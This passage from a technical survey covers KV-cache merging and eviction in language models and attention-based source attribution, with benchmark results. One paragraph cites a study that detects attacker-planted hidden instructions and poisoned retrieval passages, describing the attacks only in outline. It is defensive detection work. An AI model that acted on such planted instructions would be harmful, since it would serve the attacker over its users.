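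A merged entry also has only one position. *SelKV* tested how much positions matter by compressing the cache and then rotating the remaining keys again to close the gaps between their positions. This reduced LongChat-7B's score from 38.5 to 5.0 on a task that requires finding a particular passage in a text of 31,500 tokens. Leaving the gaps open caused models with short contexts to fall into repetitive loops in about 15% of their outputs.

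*GRKV* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most similar keys in a cache often belong to neighboring tokens rather than to distant repetitions. Merging by key similarity therefore tends to combine adjacent tokens, which may have quite different meanings.

### Counting merge tests

A direct merge test measures how much combining two cache entries changes the log-probability of the original response. The compute it needs depends mainly on the number of possible pairs. A cache of 1,000 tokens has 999 adjacent pairs and $1000 \times 999/2 = 499{,}500$ pairs in all.

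The results also become outdated as merging proceeds. To shrink the cache from 1,000 to 500 tokens, a careful tester would test all neighboring pairs, make the least harmful merge, and then test all the pairs again. This takes

$$999 + 998 + \dots + 500 = 374{,}750$$

tests. Allowing any two tokens to merge would raise the number to about 146 million. These figures assume that all layers and heads merge the same tokens. Llama-3.1-8B keeps 256 separate sets of keys and values, eight in each of its 32 layers, so choosing neighbors separately for each set would take about 96 million tests.

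Testing only the pairs that include a newly merged token would reduce the 374,750 tests to fewer than 2,000, but it assumes that each merge leaves the effects of all other merges unchanged. Single-token tests already show how often redundancy makes such assumptions false. Testing each neighboring pair only once and letting each token merge at most once wouldn't work either, because halving the cache would then require merging tokens 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, regardless of the test results.

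### Measuring the change in one layer

A test that takes less compute stops at the layer where the merge happens. It calculates the head outputs for a few recent queries, once with the original entries and once with the merged one, and adds up the squared differences. This requires only those queries and the keys and values already in the cache.

GRKV, a method from Peng and colleagues, uses this quantity to repair a cache after eviction rather than to test pairs one by one. It adjusts most of the remaining keys and values at once so that the head outputs for the last 32 prompt tokens stay close to those from the full cache. A penalty keeps the adjusted entries close to the originals.

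Their experiments on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, suggest that a smaller change in one layer doesn't always lead to a better answer. With a tenth of the cache, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.96 after eviction alone and 34.58 after the repair. Without the penalty, the method could match the head outputs more closely, but the score fell to 32.06. Repeating the adjustment two or three times also lowered the score slightly. Peng and colleagues suspect that the repeated adjustments fit the 32 queries too closely and so work less well for later ones.

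The effect of a merge can also depend on the layer. In *Lossless Token Merging Even Without Fine-Tuning in Vision Transformers*, Lee and Choi (2025) merged tokens in a single layer of an image model and measured the change in the final vector used to classify the image. For a given similarity threshold, merging in the earliest layers changed this vector much more than merging in the last ones. They attribute this to errors that accumulate over the remaining layers, though the number of token pairs above the threshold may also vary between layers.

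They also proved bounds for an error that needs no test at all. If $\delta$ is one minus the cosine between two tokens of sizes $n_i$ and $n_j$, and the merging error is the distance from each token to the merged one, weighted by size, then

$$\frac{n_i n_j}{n_i+n_j}\,\delta \;\le\; \text{merging error} \;\le\; \frac{2\,n_i n_j}{n_i+n_j}\,\delta$$

The error is between $0.5\delta$ and $\delta$ for two original tokens, and between $50\delta$ and $100\delta$ for two tokens that each represent 100 others. A token that represents many others is therefore much safer to merge with one that represents few than with another that represents many. The error does not depend on attention, so it can be large even for tokens that no later query uses.

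### Similarity and attention in image models

Most published methods choose pairs of tokens to merge by similarity, attention or both, without testing any merges. *Token Merging* compared several ways to remove 98% of the tokens over the 24 layers of an image classifier.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep all tokens | 85.96% |
| Merge similar tokens | 84.25% |
| Find similar tokens in the same way, but keep only one of each group | 81.01% |
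| Remove the tokens with the least attention | 79.48% |
| Remove random tokens | 79.22% |

Choosing which tokens to remove by attention was hardly better than choosing at random. Choosing by similarity gained about 1.5 points over attention, and averaging the tokens instead of discarding them gained another 3.2. The size correction raised accuracy from 82.15% to 83.51% in a model trained on labeled images, but lowered it from 84.25% to 83.84% in the model from the table, which was trained on images with many patches missing.

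Averaging can also create vectors unlike any the model saw in training. *Token Fusion* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2023) measured how far a feed-forward network's output strays from a straight line as its input moves from one token to another. It strayed most in the early layers, where the output for an average may be far from the average of the outputs. The method therefore discards one of two similar tokens in early layers and merges them in later ones. Averaging also shortens vectors that point in different directions. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. To correct this, the method rescales the average to the length of the longest original vector.

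Methods that rely on similarity alone can still merge tokens that contain important details. Some methods use attention to protect such tokens. *Accelerating Transformers with Spectrum-Preserving Token Merging* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each token an energy score, roughly its average similarity to all the others, with low similarities counting for little. Background patches resemble many others, so they have high energy and can be merged, while small, distinctive objects have low energy and stay separate. The paper reports that energy scores protected important tokens better than attention scores did.

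Newer methods combine several criteria. Choi and Jang (2026), in *RAPID*, remove redundant tokens in early layers and merge tokens in later layers by the score

$$s_{ij} - 50\,(A_i - \tau)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two tokens, $A_i$ is the attention that the classifying token gives to token $i$, and $\tau$ is the cutoff for the top 20% of attention. On one image classifier, this gave an accuracy of 81.25%, compared with 80.59% for ToMe, when 65 tokens remained at the end. With only four left, the figures were 72.03% and 66.47%. Kim and colleagues' method, which doesn't use attention, reached 71.03% in the second case, so most of the improvement over ToMe doesn't require attention.

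For models that process images and video, Chen, Shan and colleagues (2026) multiply similarity by a factor that favors merging in crowded groups, and never merge the 25% of tokens with the most attention. Both rules would prevent merging the two identical tokens with weights of 0.45, although merging them causes no error. The merging formula suggests combining similarity and attention differently, so that high attention counts against a merge only to the extent that the tokens differ.

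### Evidence from text

Results on images may not carry over to language models. Neighboring patches of sky or fur can be nearly identical, but neighboring words usually aren't. An image classifier also only has to produce one label, while a language model may have to repeat a name or a line of code exactly.

Tran and colleagues ran one of the closest equivalent tests on text, using BERT to classify film reviews. They reduced the number of tokens by 20% in each of the first three layers, then retrained the model. On the longer reviews, accuracy was 94.0% without merging, 93.6% with energy scores, 93.3% with ToMe and 92.4% with DiffRate, which uses attention to decide which tokens to protect. Attention therefore showed no visible advantage over similarity, though the methods also differ in other ways.

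In models that generate text, merging has often done worse than eviction. Peng and colleagues used SnapKV to keep a tenth of the cache, then tested three earlier methods for merging the evicted tokens into the remaining ones. The table gives the average LongBench scores.

| Added to SnapKV | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.96 | 33.12 |
| CaM | 32.27 | 31.30 |
| D2O | 27.44 | 28.04 |
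| AsymKV | 28.97 | 30.37 |
| GRKV | 34.58 | 33.75 |

One problem is that SnapKV keeps whole stretches of text. The evicted tokens most similar to a stretch tend to resemble the tokens at its edges, so the edge tokens receive a large share of the merges. Across several settings, they made up 16% to 21% of the remaining tokens but received 39% to 49% of the merges. With H2O, which keeps scattered tokens, GRKV produced a larger gain, from 29.65 to 31.68.

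*SelKV* found a similar pattern with a quarter of the cache. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.69 after eviction alone and 39.01 after merging all evicted tokens. Weighting each merge by the similarity of the two values, and dropping tokens whose values pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, raised the score to 39.57. A correction to the attention logits raised it to 39.81, close to SnapKV's 39.79. *EMS* (2024) also merges only sufficiently similar tokens and evicts the rest.

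*SelKV* replaces the logarithm-of-size correction, which is exact only if the merged tokens would have received equal attention. A remaining entry keeps its own key and can absorb up to about 200 tokens. If it absorbs 99 tokens that each had a thousandth of its attention, the combined weight of all 100 is only about 1.1 times its own, but the size correction would multiply its weight by 100 before normalization. *SelKV* therefore uses the absorbed tokens' measured attention in its correction, where attention helps set the strength of a merged entry rather than choose what to merge.

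Attention can also determine how much each token contributes to a merge. *WeightedKV* (2025) discards the keys of unimportant tokens and merges their values into those of neighboring tokens, weighted by average attention. This gave lower perplexity than eviction, but the comparison used only one book.

There is little evidence that the tokens with the most attention need to be protected from merging. In GRKV, the LongBench average rose from 34.34 to 34.58 when the 10% of remaining tokens with the most attention were left unchanged. Protecting 20% gave 34.28, slightly below the score with no protection. These differences are small and may be due to chance.

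## Predicting which cached tokens will be needed later

Cache eviction is the largest practical use of attention scores. It is difficult because an eviction method has to discard tokens before the model has produced the queries that might depend on them, and it can't recover those tokens later.

Suppose a head may keep at most $K$ tokens. Let $o(q)$ be its output for a query $q$ with the full cache, and $o_R(q)$ its output with only the tokens in the set $R$. The best set is the one that changes the output least on average over future queries:

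$$R^* = \arg\min_{|R| \le K}\ \mathbb{E}_q\,\lVert o(q) - o_R(q)\rVert$$

The deletion formula gives this change directly for a known query. But future queries don't exist yet, so eviction methods use past queries instead. Past queries may attend to different tokens than future ones will, a problem Bilal and colleagues call the query-reference mismatch.

When a model answers a short question about a long document, the prompt fills the cache, and eviction usually happens once, after prefill. A cache of 128 entries keeps only 0.1% of a 128K-token prompt. When a model reasons at length about a short question, the text it generates fills the cache, and eviction happens repeatedly during decoding.

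### Attention from past queries

H2O, from 2023, and SnapKV, from 2024, are the starting points for most later methods. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, slightly adapted, they score cached token $i$ at step $t$ as follows:

$$s_i^{\text{H2O}} = \sum_{t'=i}^{t} \alpha_{t'i} \qquad\qquad s_i^{\text{SnapKV}} = \sum_{t'=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_{t'i}$$

H2O scores each cached token using the attention from every past query, while SnapKV uses only the last $w$ queries, often 32. SnapKV then gives each token the highest score in its neighborhood, so it tends to keep short stretches of text.

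The two rules can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose an early token received a weight of 0.02 from each of 500 queries and nothing since, while a token that entered the cache ten steps ago has received 0.2 from each of the ten queries since. H2O scores them 10 and 2, while SnapKV scores them 0 and 2. SnapKV's ranking is better if the next queries resemble the most recent ones, but H2O's may be better if the text is about to return to an earlier topic.

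For long documents, either rule works much better than choosing tokens without a score. Bilal and colleagues report averages for Mistral-7B with 512 cache entries on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. SnapKV scored 40.26 and H2O 37.22, compared with 42.51 for the full cache. Keeping only the first few tokens and the most recent ones scored 29.60.

### Sampling likely future queries

A model can provide examples of its own future queries if it starts to answer before anything is evicted. Bilal and colleagues use this idea in LORE-KV, which they introduced in October 2026:

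1. Process the prompt and store the queries of its last 32 tokens.
2. Sample four continuations of eight tokens each from the same model, and store their queries too.
3. For each stored query and each prompt token, use the deletion formula to calculate how much the head's contribution to the residual stream would change without the token.
4. Average the squared size of this change over the prompt queries, and do the same for each continuation. Add the prompt average to a weighted average of the results for the four continuations.
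5. In each head, keep the tokens with the highest totals. Always keep the first token, the last 32 and any markers that structure the prompt.
6. Discard the continuations and generate the actual response from the smaller cache.

The table gives LongBench averages for Mistral-7B with 128 cache entries. AnDPro, from 2025, is the strongest earlier method that Bilal and colleagues tested under the same conditions. It also uses the value vectors but does not sample continuations.

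| Method | LongBench average |
|---|---|
| Full cache | 42.51 |
| LORE-KV without continuations | 35.87 |
| LORE-KV with one continuation | 39.81 |
| LORE-KV with four continuations | 40.28 |
| AnDPro | 38.96 |

A single continuation of eight tokens provided 89% of the total gain. With four continuations, increasing their length from 2 to 16 tokens raised the score from 38.96 to 40.34. Giving more weight to the continuations that seemed more reliable made little difference.

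LORE-KV improves less on existing methods than on the version without continuations. AnDPro, which uses only the prompt, scored 3.1 points more than that version, and LORE-KV scored 1.3 points more than AnDPro. Three runs with different random continuations gave a 95% interval of 39.97 to 40.59, so LORE-KV's advantage over AnDPro is unlikely to be due to which continuations were sampled.

The advantage also depends on the model and the task. With 128 entries, it was 2.75 points for Qwen2.5-14B, but for Llama-3.1-8B the averages were almost equal, at 46.11 and 46.06. LORE-KV did better on questions that require several documents but worse on code completion, scoring 59.0 and 50.2 on two datasets where AnDPro scored 62.3 and 56.3. With 1,024 entries, the differences were small for most models.

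The benefit was largest for long prompts. On RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding planted facts and tracking variables, LORE-KV's lead over AnDPro with Llama-3.1-8B and 128 entries was 3.25 points for prompts of 16K tokens, 8.13 for 64K and 11.65 for 128K. The method must discard a larger share of the tokens when the prompt is longer, so each wrong choice may lower the score more.

Bilal and colleagues also checked whether the sampled queries resemble the real ones. They measured how close each query from the actual response was to its nearest stored query, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was 0.785 with the prompt queries alone, 0.786 with one continuation added and 0.811 with eight. Adding one continuation gave most of the improvement in accuracy but almost none of the improvement in similarity. Bilal and colleagues point out that this measure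 compares directions and does not measure the effect of losing a token. A few of the new queries might attend to exactly the tokens the answer requires, which would barely change an average over all queries.

Results on individual prompts give more direct evidence. The worse the prompt queries matched the later queries, the more LORE-KV tended to outperform the version without continuations at preserving the original head outputs, with rank correlations of 0.53 on LongBench and 0.51 on RULER.

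Sampling the continuations makes LORE-KV slower than AnDPro. In tests on Mistral and Llama, it took 1.46 to 2.77 times as long per example. For Mistral on LongBench with 128 entries, LORE-KV took 17.5 seconds and AnDPro took 7.9. The sampling happens once per request, so the added time matters less when the response is long. Memory use also peaks before eviction, because LORE-KV makes a temporary copy of the full cache for each continuation.

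### Attention compared with deletion cost

LORE-KV chooses its queries separately from its formula, so Bilal and colleagues could test the formula's effect on its own. They kept the sampled queries and replaced the deletion cost with accumulated attention. This and two other changes to the formula each altered the LongBench average by at most 0.09 points, less than the variation between random samples. Changing the queries had altered it by about four points.

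Within a head, ranking tokens by attention weight can give a quite different order from ranking them by the effect of deleting them, but these differences hardly affected eviction here. One reason may be that LORE-KV always keeps the first token, which is usually the attention sink and so has the weight that is most misleading about its token's content. The result is also an average over 16 datasets, so gains on some could have cancelled losses on others.

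### Generations that never stop

During long reasoning, the model's queries change as it moves from one step to the next. A token that looked important when the model wrote it may become irrelevant a thousand tokens later, or the reverse. Kolawole and Smith designed EpiKV for this situation. Every 128 decoding steps, if the cache has exceeded its limit, the method chooses what to keep:

1. Keep the whole prompt and the 128 most recent tokens.
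2. Divide the rest of the cache into segments of 128 tokens, and give each a quota of 64, 32 or 8 tokens, depending on how much the numbers in its keys vary.
3. Fill each quota with the tokens that receive the most attention from the last eight queries.
4. If there is still room, add the evicted tokens that receive the most attention from the same queries.

The full EpiKV method selects tokens by recent attention. Only a simpler version ranks them by the "epiphany" score that EpiKV is named after. This score is based on changes in the residual stream and stays fixed once the model has generated the token. The simpler version also leaves any cache space beyond the quotas unused.

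Kolawole and Smith tested the methods on 495 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, with two reasoning models and a limit of 8,192 generated tokens. They divided the errors into wrong answers and responses that reached the limit without finishing. The table gives the counts for a cache of 1,024 tokens. RaaS, another method, keeps the tokens that have received substantial attention most recently.

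| Method | Llama-8B, unfinished | Llama-8B, wrong answer | Qwen-7B, unfinished | Qwen-7B, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eviction | 89 | 60 | 55 | 49 |
| EpiKV | 91 | 56 | 73 | 50 |
| EpiKV, fixed score | 122 | 60 | 93 | 52 |
| RaaS | 87 | 62 | 99 | 50 |
| H2O | 97 | 68 | 124 | 48 |
| ThinKV | 158 | 143 | 191 | 153 |

With most methods, eviction added few or no wrong answers, and nearly all the additional errors were responses that didn't finish. Only ThinKV, which sets a quota for each segment according to its type, also produced many more wrong answers.

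One problem was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2. With the fixed score, the model found the correct answer, 2220, restated it 279 times and then wrote the digit 2 until it reached the limit. With the full version of EpiKV, it checked the same answer and stopped after 3,505 tokens.

Kolawole and Smith doubled the length limit for 100 of the problems on Llama-8B to check whether unfinished responses just needed more room. With the fixed score, 18 of 23 unfinished responses also reached the new limit, and the extra length produced only two more correct answers. With the full method, 10 of 16 reached it, and there were only three more correct answers. Most of the unfinished responses therefore seem to have been stuck in loops, though six of the 16 from the full method did end.

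Methods with similar accuracy can also solve quite different sets of problems. On Llama-8B, RaaS and the model without eviction each made 149 errors, but each solved 42 problems that the other did not. In about three quarters of these cases, the response failed to finish under one of the two conditions. The contents of the cache therefore affect which responses loop, and removing tokens sometimes prevents a loop.

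### Current queries and fixed scores

Keeping more tokens did not solve the problem when the score was fixed. Kolawole and Smith added the parts of the full method separately, using the first 100 problems, Llama-8B and a cache of 1,024 tokens.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed score, spare room unused | 66% |
| Fixed score, spare room filled by the same score | 62% |
| Recent attention, spare room unused | 71% |
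| Recent attention, spare room filled by the same attention | 76% |

Using the fixed score to fill the spare room increased the number of unfinished responses from 23 to 38. Only the last version differed significantly from the first. On Qwen-7B with the same cache size, the four accuracies were 78%, 73%, 76% and 79%, so the benefit of recent attention was much less clear.

The full set of 495 problems gives stronger evidence. With 1,024 tokens in the cache, the full method was more accurate than the fixed-score version by 7.1 points on Llama-8B and 4.5 points on Qwen-7B. It had no advantage with 4,096 tokens, when eviction was less frequent. RaaS, which also uses attention from current queries, was statistically indistinguishable from EpiKV in accuracy on Llama-8B at every cache size.

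Implementation can matter more than the choice among these scores. When a program evicts tokens, it can keep the remaining ones at their original positions or renumber them to close the gaps. With 512 tokens in the cache, H2O solved 61% of the problems when the tokens kept their positions and 1% when the program renumbered them. All 100 responses reached the limit with renumbering. The two tests ran on different systems, but that could not plausibly explain such a large difference. A poor published result for H2O may therefore be weak evidence of how well attention ranks tokens.

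### Keeping the prompt and evicting at random

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether eviction during long reasoning needs a score at all. Their method, Random Attention, always keeps the prompt and a small buffer of recent tokens. When the cache is full, each head keeps a random selection of the other tokens. It repeats the selection every 64 steps, so a token has to be selected many times to stay in the cache for long.

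They compared it with four scoring methods: SnapKV; R-KV, which combines SnapKV's score with a penalty for keys that resemble others in the cache; VaSE, which favors tokens whose values contain a wide range of numbers; and TriAttention, which predicts future attention from typical queries measured in advance. They tested three Qwen3 models and Phi-4-reasoning on six tasks in mathematics, science and programming. The cache held about a quarter of a typical response, or a third for programming.

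The main results contain 60 comparisons between Random Attention and a scoring method on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning. Random Attention was significantly better in 31 of them and significantly worse in one. On Qwen3-14B, a scoring method was significantly better in three cases, by 2.1 to 2.6 points. TriAttention, the strongest competitor, had about the same overall accuracy as random eviction.

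Random eviction was also faster, generating 32% to 43% more tokens per second than TriAttention in vLLM with the same cache size. Calculating TriAttention's scores takes little time for a single request, but when a server handles 128 requests at once, all of them wait whenever the program compresses one request's cache.

Much of the difference between the methods came from how they treat the prompt. TriAttention always keeps it, while the released versions of the other three allow most prompt tokens to be dropped from the cache like any other token. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with every method keeping the full prompt. The table gives the accuracy before and after this change for two combinations of model and task. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

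| Method | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3% → 82.9% | 44.2% → 66.7% |
| R-KV | 81.0% → 81.2% | 63.6% → 65.5% |
| VaSE | 80.9% → 81.2% | 56.2% → 66.4% |
| Most recent tokens | 24.6% → 84.3% | 32.3% → 65.8% |
| Random tokens | 45.9% → 87.4% | 43.4% → 67.8% |
| Full cache | 93.9% | 70.7% |

Among the three scoring methods, SnapKV gained most from protecting the prompt, because it had discarded most of the question. In the four combinations of model and task that the researchers logged, a given head kept 11% to 22% of the prompt under SnapKV, compared with 26% to 67% under R-KV. The two methods without a score gained even more, because they keep little or none of the prompt without protection. Once every method kept the prompt, scoring tokens helped little or not at all. On Qwen3-4B, all three scoring methods did worse than keeping the most recent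 tokens.

This is consistent with the LongBench results, where scores helped a great deal, because there the long document is part of the prompt and the method has to decide which parts of it to discard. Protecting the whole prompt works only if the prompt is short. It is already harder with programming problems, whose prompts average 557 tokens and at their longest take up about half of the cache. TriAttention's only significant win in the main results was on these problems, by about three points on Qwen3-32B.

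### Why random eviction loses so little

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to two kinds of redundancy. Reasoning models repeat the values they are still using, so a recent copy often remains after the original is gone. Each head also has its own copy of every token.

To test the second kind, the researchers inserted a made-up fact, such as "Let zq = 4729", into mathematical reasoning that a model had written. After another 1,536 tokens, they asked for the value. They controlled which of Qwen3-4B's eight key-value heads kept the fact and applied random eviction to everything else.

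| Heads that kept the fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 3% |
| Second-best single head | 1% |
| These two together | 60% |
| Three heads | 83% |
| All eight | 99% |

The effect of keeping a token in one head depends strongly on which other heads also have it. Restoring the fact to one head at a time would show almost no effect, even though restoring it to two of those heads together is enough for most correct answers.

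The heads didn't need complete copies of the fact. When the researchers spread its tokens across heads so that no head had two consecutive tokens, the model gave the correct value in 33% of cases, compared with 39% when the same amount of information stayed in intact sentences.

A token is more likely to survive in at least one head when each head makes its own random selection. Among tokens written 1,000 to 2,000 positions earlier, a given head still had 18.8%, but 77.6% survived in at least one head. When all heads used the same random selection, both figures were 16.1%, because a token lost from one head was lost from all of them.

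Even so, sharing one selection across heads hardly affected accuracy on real problems. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 87.4% with separate selections and 87.1% with a shared one. With half the cache, it scored 78.9% and 78.8%, respectively. Repetition in the text was apparently enough for these problems. The copies in different heads mattered in the planted-fact test because the model had no chance to repeat the fact.

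### Comparing EpiKV with random eviction

Kolawole and Smith found that a better ranking improves accuracy, while Wang and colleagues found that ranking contributes almost nothing. Both studies used MATH-500 with a cache of about 1,000 tokens, but their findings don't directly contradict each other because Kolawole and Smith did not test a random method and Wang and colleagues did not test EpiKV.

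Some of EpiKV's advantage over H2O and ThinKV may come from keeping the prompt. EpiKV and RaaS always keep it, but in Kolawole and Smith's tests, H2O protected only four initial tokens besides the recent ones, and ThinKV protected only recent tokens. Prompt protection can't explain EpiKV's advantage over the fixed-score version, because both keep the prompt.

That comparison shows that recent attention was better than one fixed score, but that score might be worse than random selection. A score can repeatedly favor the same kinds of token and leave large gaps elsewhere, whereas random selection covers the whole text. Adding the segment quotas to a version that ranked all tokens by the fixed score raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points with small caches, which suggests that coverage matters. On Llama-8B, however, another version without quotas did about as well as the one with them.

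EpiKV also applies one selection to every head and layer. A wrong decision then removes a token everywhere, so the ranking should matter more than when each head chooses separately. Kolawole and Smith adapted R-KV and LongFlow, another attention-based method, to this design by averaging their scores over heads and layers, which could have removed useful differences between heads. But Wang and colleagues found that a shared random selection gave almost the same accuracy as separate random selections, so the single selection is unlikely to explain the disagreement by itself.

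The difference in decoding is a more likely cause. Kolawole and Smith had the model always choose the most probable token and stopped it after 8,192 tokens. Wang and colleagues sampled tokens at random from the model's probabilities and allowed up to 32,768. Sampling can break a loop that would otherwise continue, and a higher limit gives the model more room to recover. If EpiKV's ranking helps mainly by preventing loops, it would help less under Wang and colleagues' settings.

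The response lengths in Wang and colleagues' tests fit this account, although they did not count loops. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 5,300 tokens with the full cache, 7,100 with random eviction and 14,200 with SnapKV, which was also the least accurate. SnapKV had evicted much of the prompt in this test, so the model may have kept writing because it no longer had the full question.

Kolawole and Smith also used different models. Both were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and may repeat intermediate results less often than Qwen3 or Phi-4-reasoning. Running random eviction in their setup, with the prompt protected and the errors divided in the same way, would show whether evicting tokens by recent attention works better than using no score.

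### Facts stated only once

Random eviction fails when the model needs a fact that appears only once, outside the protected prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by stating a passcode in the text and asking for it after 57 rounds of eviction. With a cache of 1,024 tokens, a token has about a 94% chance of surviving each round in a given head, and about a 3% chance of surviving all 57.

| Method | Passcode reproduced |
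|---|---|
| Random Attention | 0% |
| SnapKV | 0.4% |
| TriAttention | 1.6% |
| VaSE | 34.4% |
| R-KV | 83.6% |

SnapKV did almost as badly as random eviction. Until the question appears, the model is unlikely to attend much to the passcode, so recent attention does not indicate that it will be needed. TriAttention, which is designed to predict future attention, did little better. R-KV probably succeeded because it penalizes similar keys. A passcode resembles nothing else in the cache, so it avoids the penalty even if no query has attended to it.

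R-KV's success here did not carry over to ordinary reasoning, where it was the most accurate eviction method in only one of the 15 combinations of model and task in the main results. Wang and colleagues argue that such facts are rare in reasoning because the model keeps restating what it needs. These facts may be more common when a program inserts outside information, such as search results, during the response, since the model may not repeat a detail from it until much later.

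## Estimates that cost less than a full test

In the example with the 400-sentence prompt, recomputing attention from the response took about a hundredth of a scoring pass (one forward pass over the prompt and response), while leaving out each sentence in turn took 210 passes. Several methods need an amount of computation between these two. They improve on attention by adding a few perturbation tests, the value vectors or a gradient.

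### Learning how much each head should count

Averaging attention over all heads gives the same importance to heads that attend to the source of an answer and heads that attend to sinks or unrelated text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, which uses perturbation tests to learn one coefficient for each head. For a source $s$ and a response $R$ of $|R|$ tokens, the score is

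$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h A_h(s), \qquad A_h(s) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R}\sum_{i \in s}\alpha^h_{ti}$$

where $\alpha^h_{ti}$ is the attention weight in head $h$ and $\theta_h$ is that head's coefficient. Setting all the coefficients to the same value gives average attention. A coefficient can also be negative, in which case attention from that head lowers a source's score. The training works as follows:

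1. Let the model answer 2,000 prompts.
2. For each response, make 32 random versions of the context, hiding each token with a probability of 1/2, and record the probability of the original response.
3. Predict the result for each version by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
4. Starting from equal coefficients, adjust them until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the actual probabilities, converted to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

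ContextCite also fits a linear formula to the results of random deletions, but it fits a weight for each sentence of one context, so every new response needs new tests. AT2 instead fits a coefficient for each of the model's attention heads and can reuse those coefficients to score any later response.

The training takes $2{,}000 \times 32 = 64{,}000$ forward passes. At the speed Kolawole and Smith measured for an 8-billion-parameter model, this would take about 12 hours on one A100 GPU if every text had 8,192 tokens. After training, scoring a response takes less than half as long as a forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights, and about an eighth as long as a backward pass, which computes gradients.

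Training AT2 takes about 64,000 passes. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per response, so it would use as many after about $64{,}000/32 = 2{,}000$ responses, or after 250 responses at 256 passes each. These figures count responses rather than sentences because one pass gives the probability of every sentence in a response. ContextCite is therefore the better choice for someone checking a few dozen answers, while a service that attributes thousands of answers a day would make up for AT2's training passes almost immediately.

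Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models with at most 8 billion parameters, using 400 examples from each dataset. The tasks included summarizing news, answering questions from documents, and tracing an answer back to the model's own reasoning. They measured the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 consistently did better than average attention and the size of the gradient at each token. They also compared it with surrogate models fitted separately to each response using 32 to 256 deletions, and AT2 did about as well as the surrogates that used a substantial number. It did this well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. That model's heads evidently contained the necessary information, but averaging them had obscured it.

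AT2 also gave better results than average attention or a surrogate with 32 deletions when the researchers used the scores to remove irrelevant passages from HotpotQA prompts before the model answered.

The formula adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent the effect of two sentences that matter only together. Attention also helps produce the whole distribution over next tokens, not just the token the model outputs. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it may attend to the evidence for both, and AT2 can then give a high score to evidence for "dog" in a response that says "cat".

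### Transfer to new tasks and models

The coefficients transferred well between ordinary tasks. AT2 performed about as well when trained on a general collection of instructions as when trained on the task itself. Coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

The results were less consistent when the task was to find text planted by an attacker. In *AttnTrace*, Wang and colleagues had each method pick the five pieces of text most responsible for a manipulated answer, and measured precision, the share of these that the attacker had planted. When the attacker had hidden instructions in long documents, AT2's precision was 0.86 to 0.95 on three datasets, compared with 0.72 to 0.81 for average attention. When the attacker had added false passages to a search collection, AT2's precision was lower than average attention's on all three datasets, at 0.60 to 0.66 compared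 with 0.75 to 0.87.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the most useful heads depend on the task. Text length could also have contributed. Their version of average attention divides by the number of tokens in a text, while AT2's formula adds up the weights and so tends to give longer texts higher scores. This makes little difference in the hidden-instruction tests, where every piece of text had 100 words, but retrieved passages can vary in length. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the attention of each head to predict the effect of hiding parts of an image. It avoids this problem by averaging over the tokens in each region.

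The coefficients have to be trained separately for each model, because a head's number and layer don't indicate its role in another model. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest coefficients were in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they were spread more evenly. Anyone who changes models often would have to repeat the 64,000 passes each time, which makes the method less likely to save compute overall.

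### Using the deletion formula for eviction

The deletion formula gives the exact effect of removing a token from one head for a known query, without any training or extra forward passes. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, used the length of this change as an eviction score:

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\,\lVert v - o\rVert$$

They also combined it with existing methods. For example, they divided each of H2O's accumulated scores by the total, because the scores do not sum to 1, and used the result in place of $a$. The formula is then no longer exact for any particular query, but it still takes the values into account.

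With 2,048 cache entries, adding the formula raised Llama-3.1-8B's LongBench average from 39.6 to 40.1 for SnapKV and from 37.5 to 38.2 for TOVA, which uses attention from the latest query only. H2O's score rose from 16.9 to 33.3, but it started unusually low, so the smaller gains are probably more typical. A simplified version that replaces the head output $o$ with the plain average of all the values raised SnapKV's score to 40.7, slightly more than the exact formula did. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on calculating the one-head effect exactly.

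DropKV, from October 2026, applies the formula to several queries. In each head, it takes the following steps:

1. Calculate the attention weights and head outputs for the last eight queries of the prompt.
2. For each cached token, add up the squared change that its deletion would cause for each of these queries.
3. Give each token the highest score in its neighborhood, as SnapKV does.
4. Protect the last eight tokens and evict the tokens with the lowest scores.

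Two earlier methods use the values differently. CriticalKV fills part of the cache by attention alone, then ranks the other tokens by their attention weight times the length of their value after multiplication by the head's final matrix. AnDPro multiplies the attention weight by the dot product of the value and the head output, so it favors tokens whose values point in the same direction as the output. If a token's value equals the output, deleting the token leaves the output unchanged. DropKV gives such a token the lowest possible score, but AnDPro tends to keep it.

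The table gives average RULER scores for 128K-token prompts with 5% of the cache. Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same amount of cache.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 84.8 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| SnapKV | 79.6 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
| CriticalKV | 78.7 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| AnDPro | 79.7 | 81.4 | 79.9 |
| DropKV | 82.0 | 85.4 | 83.8 |

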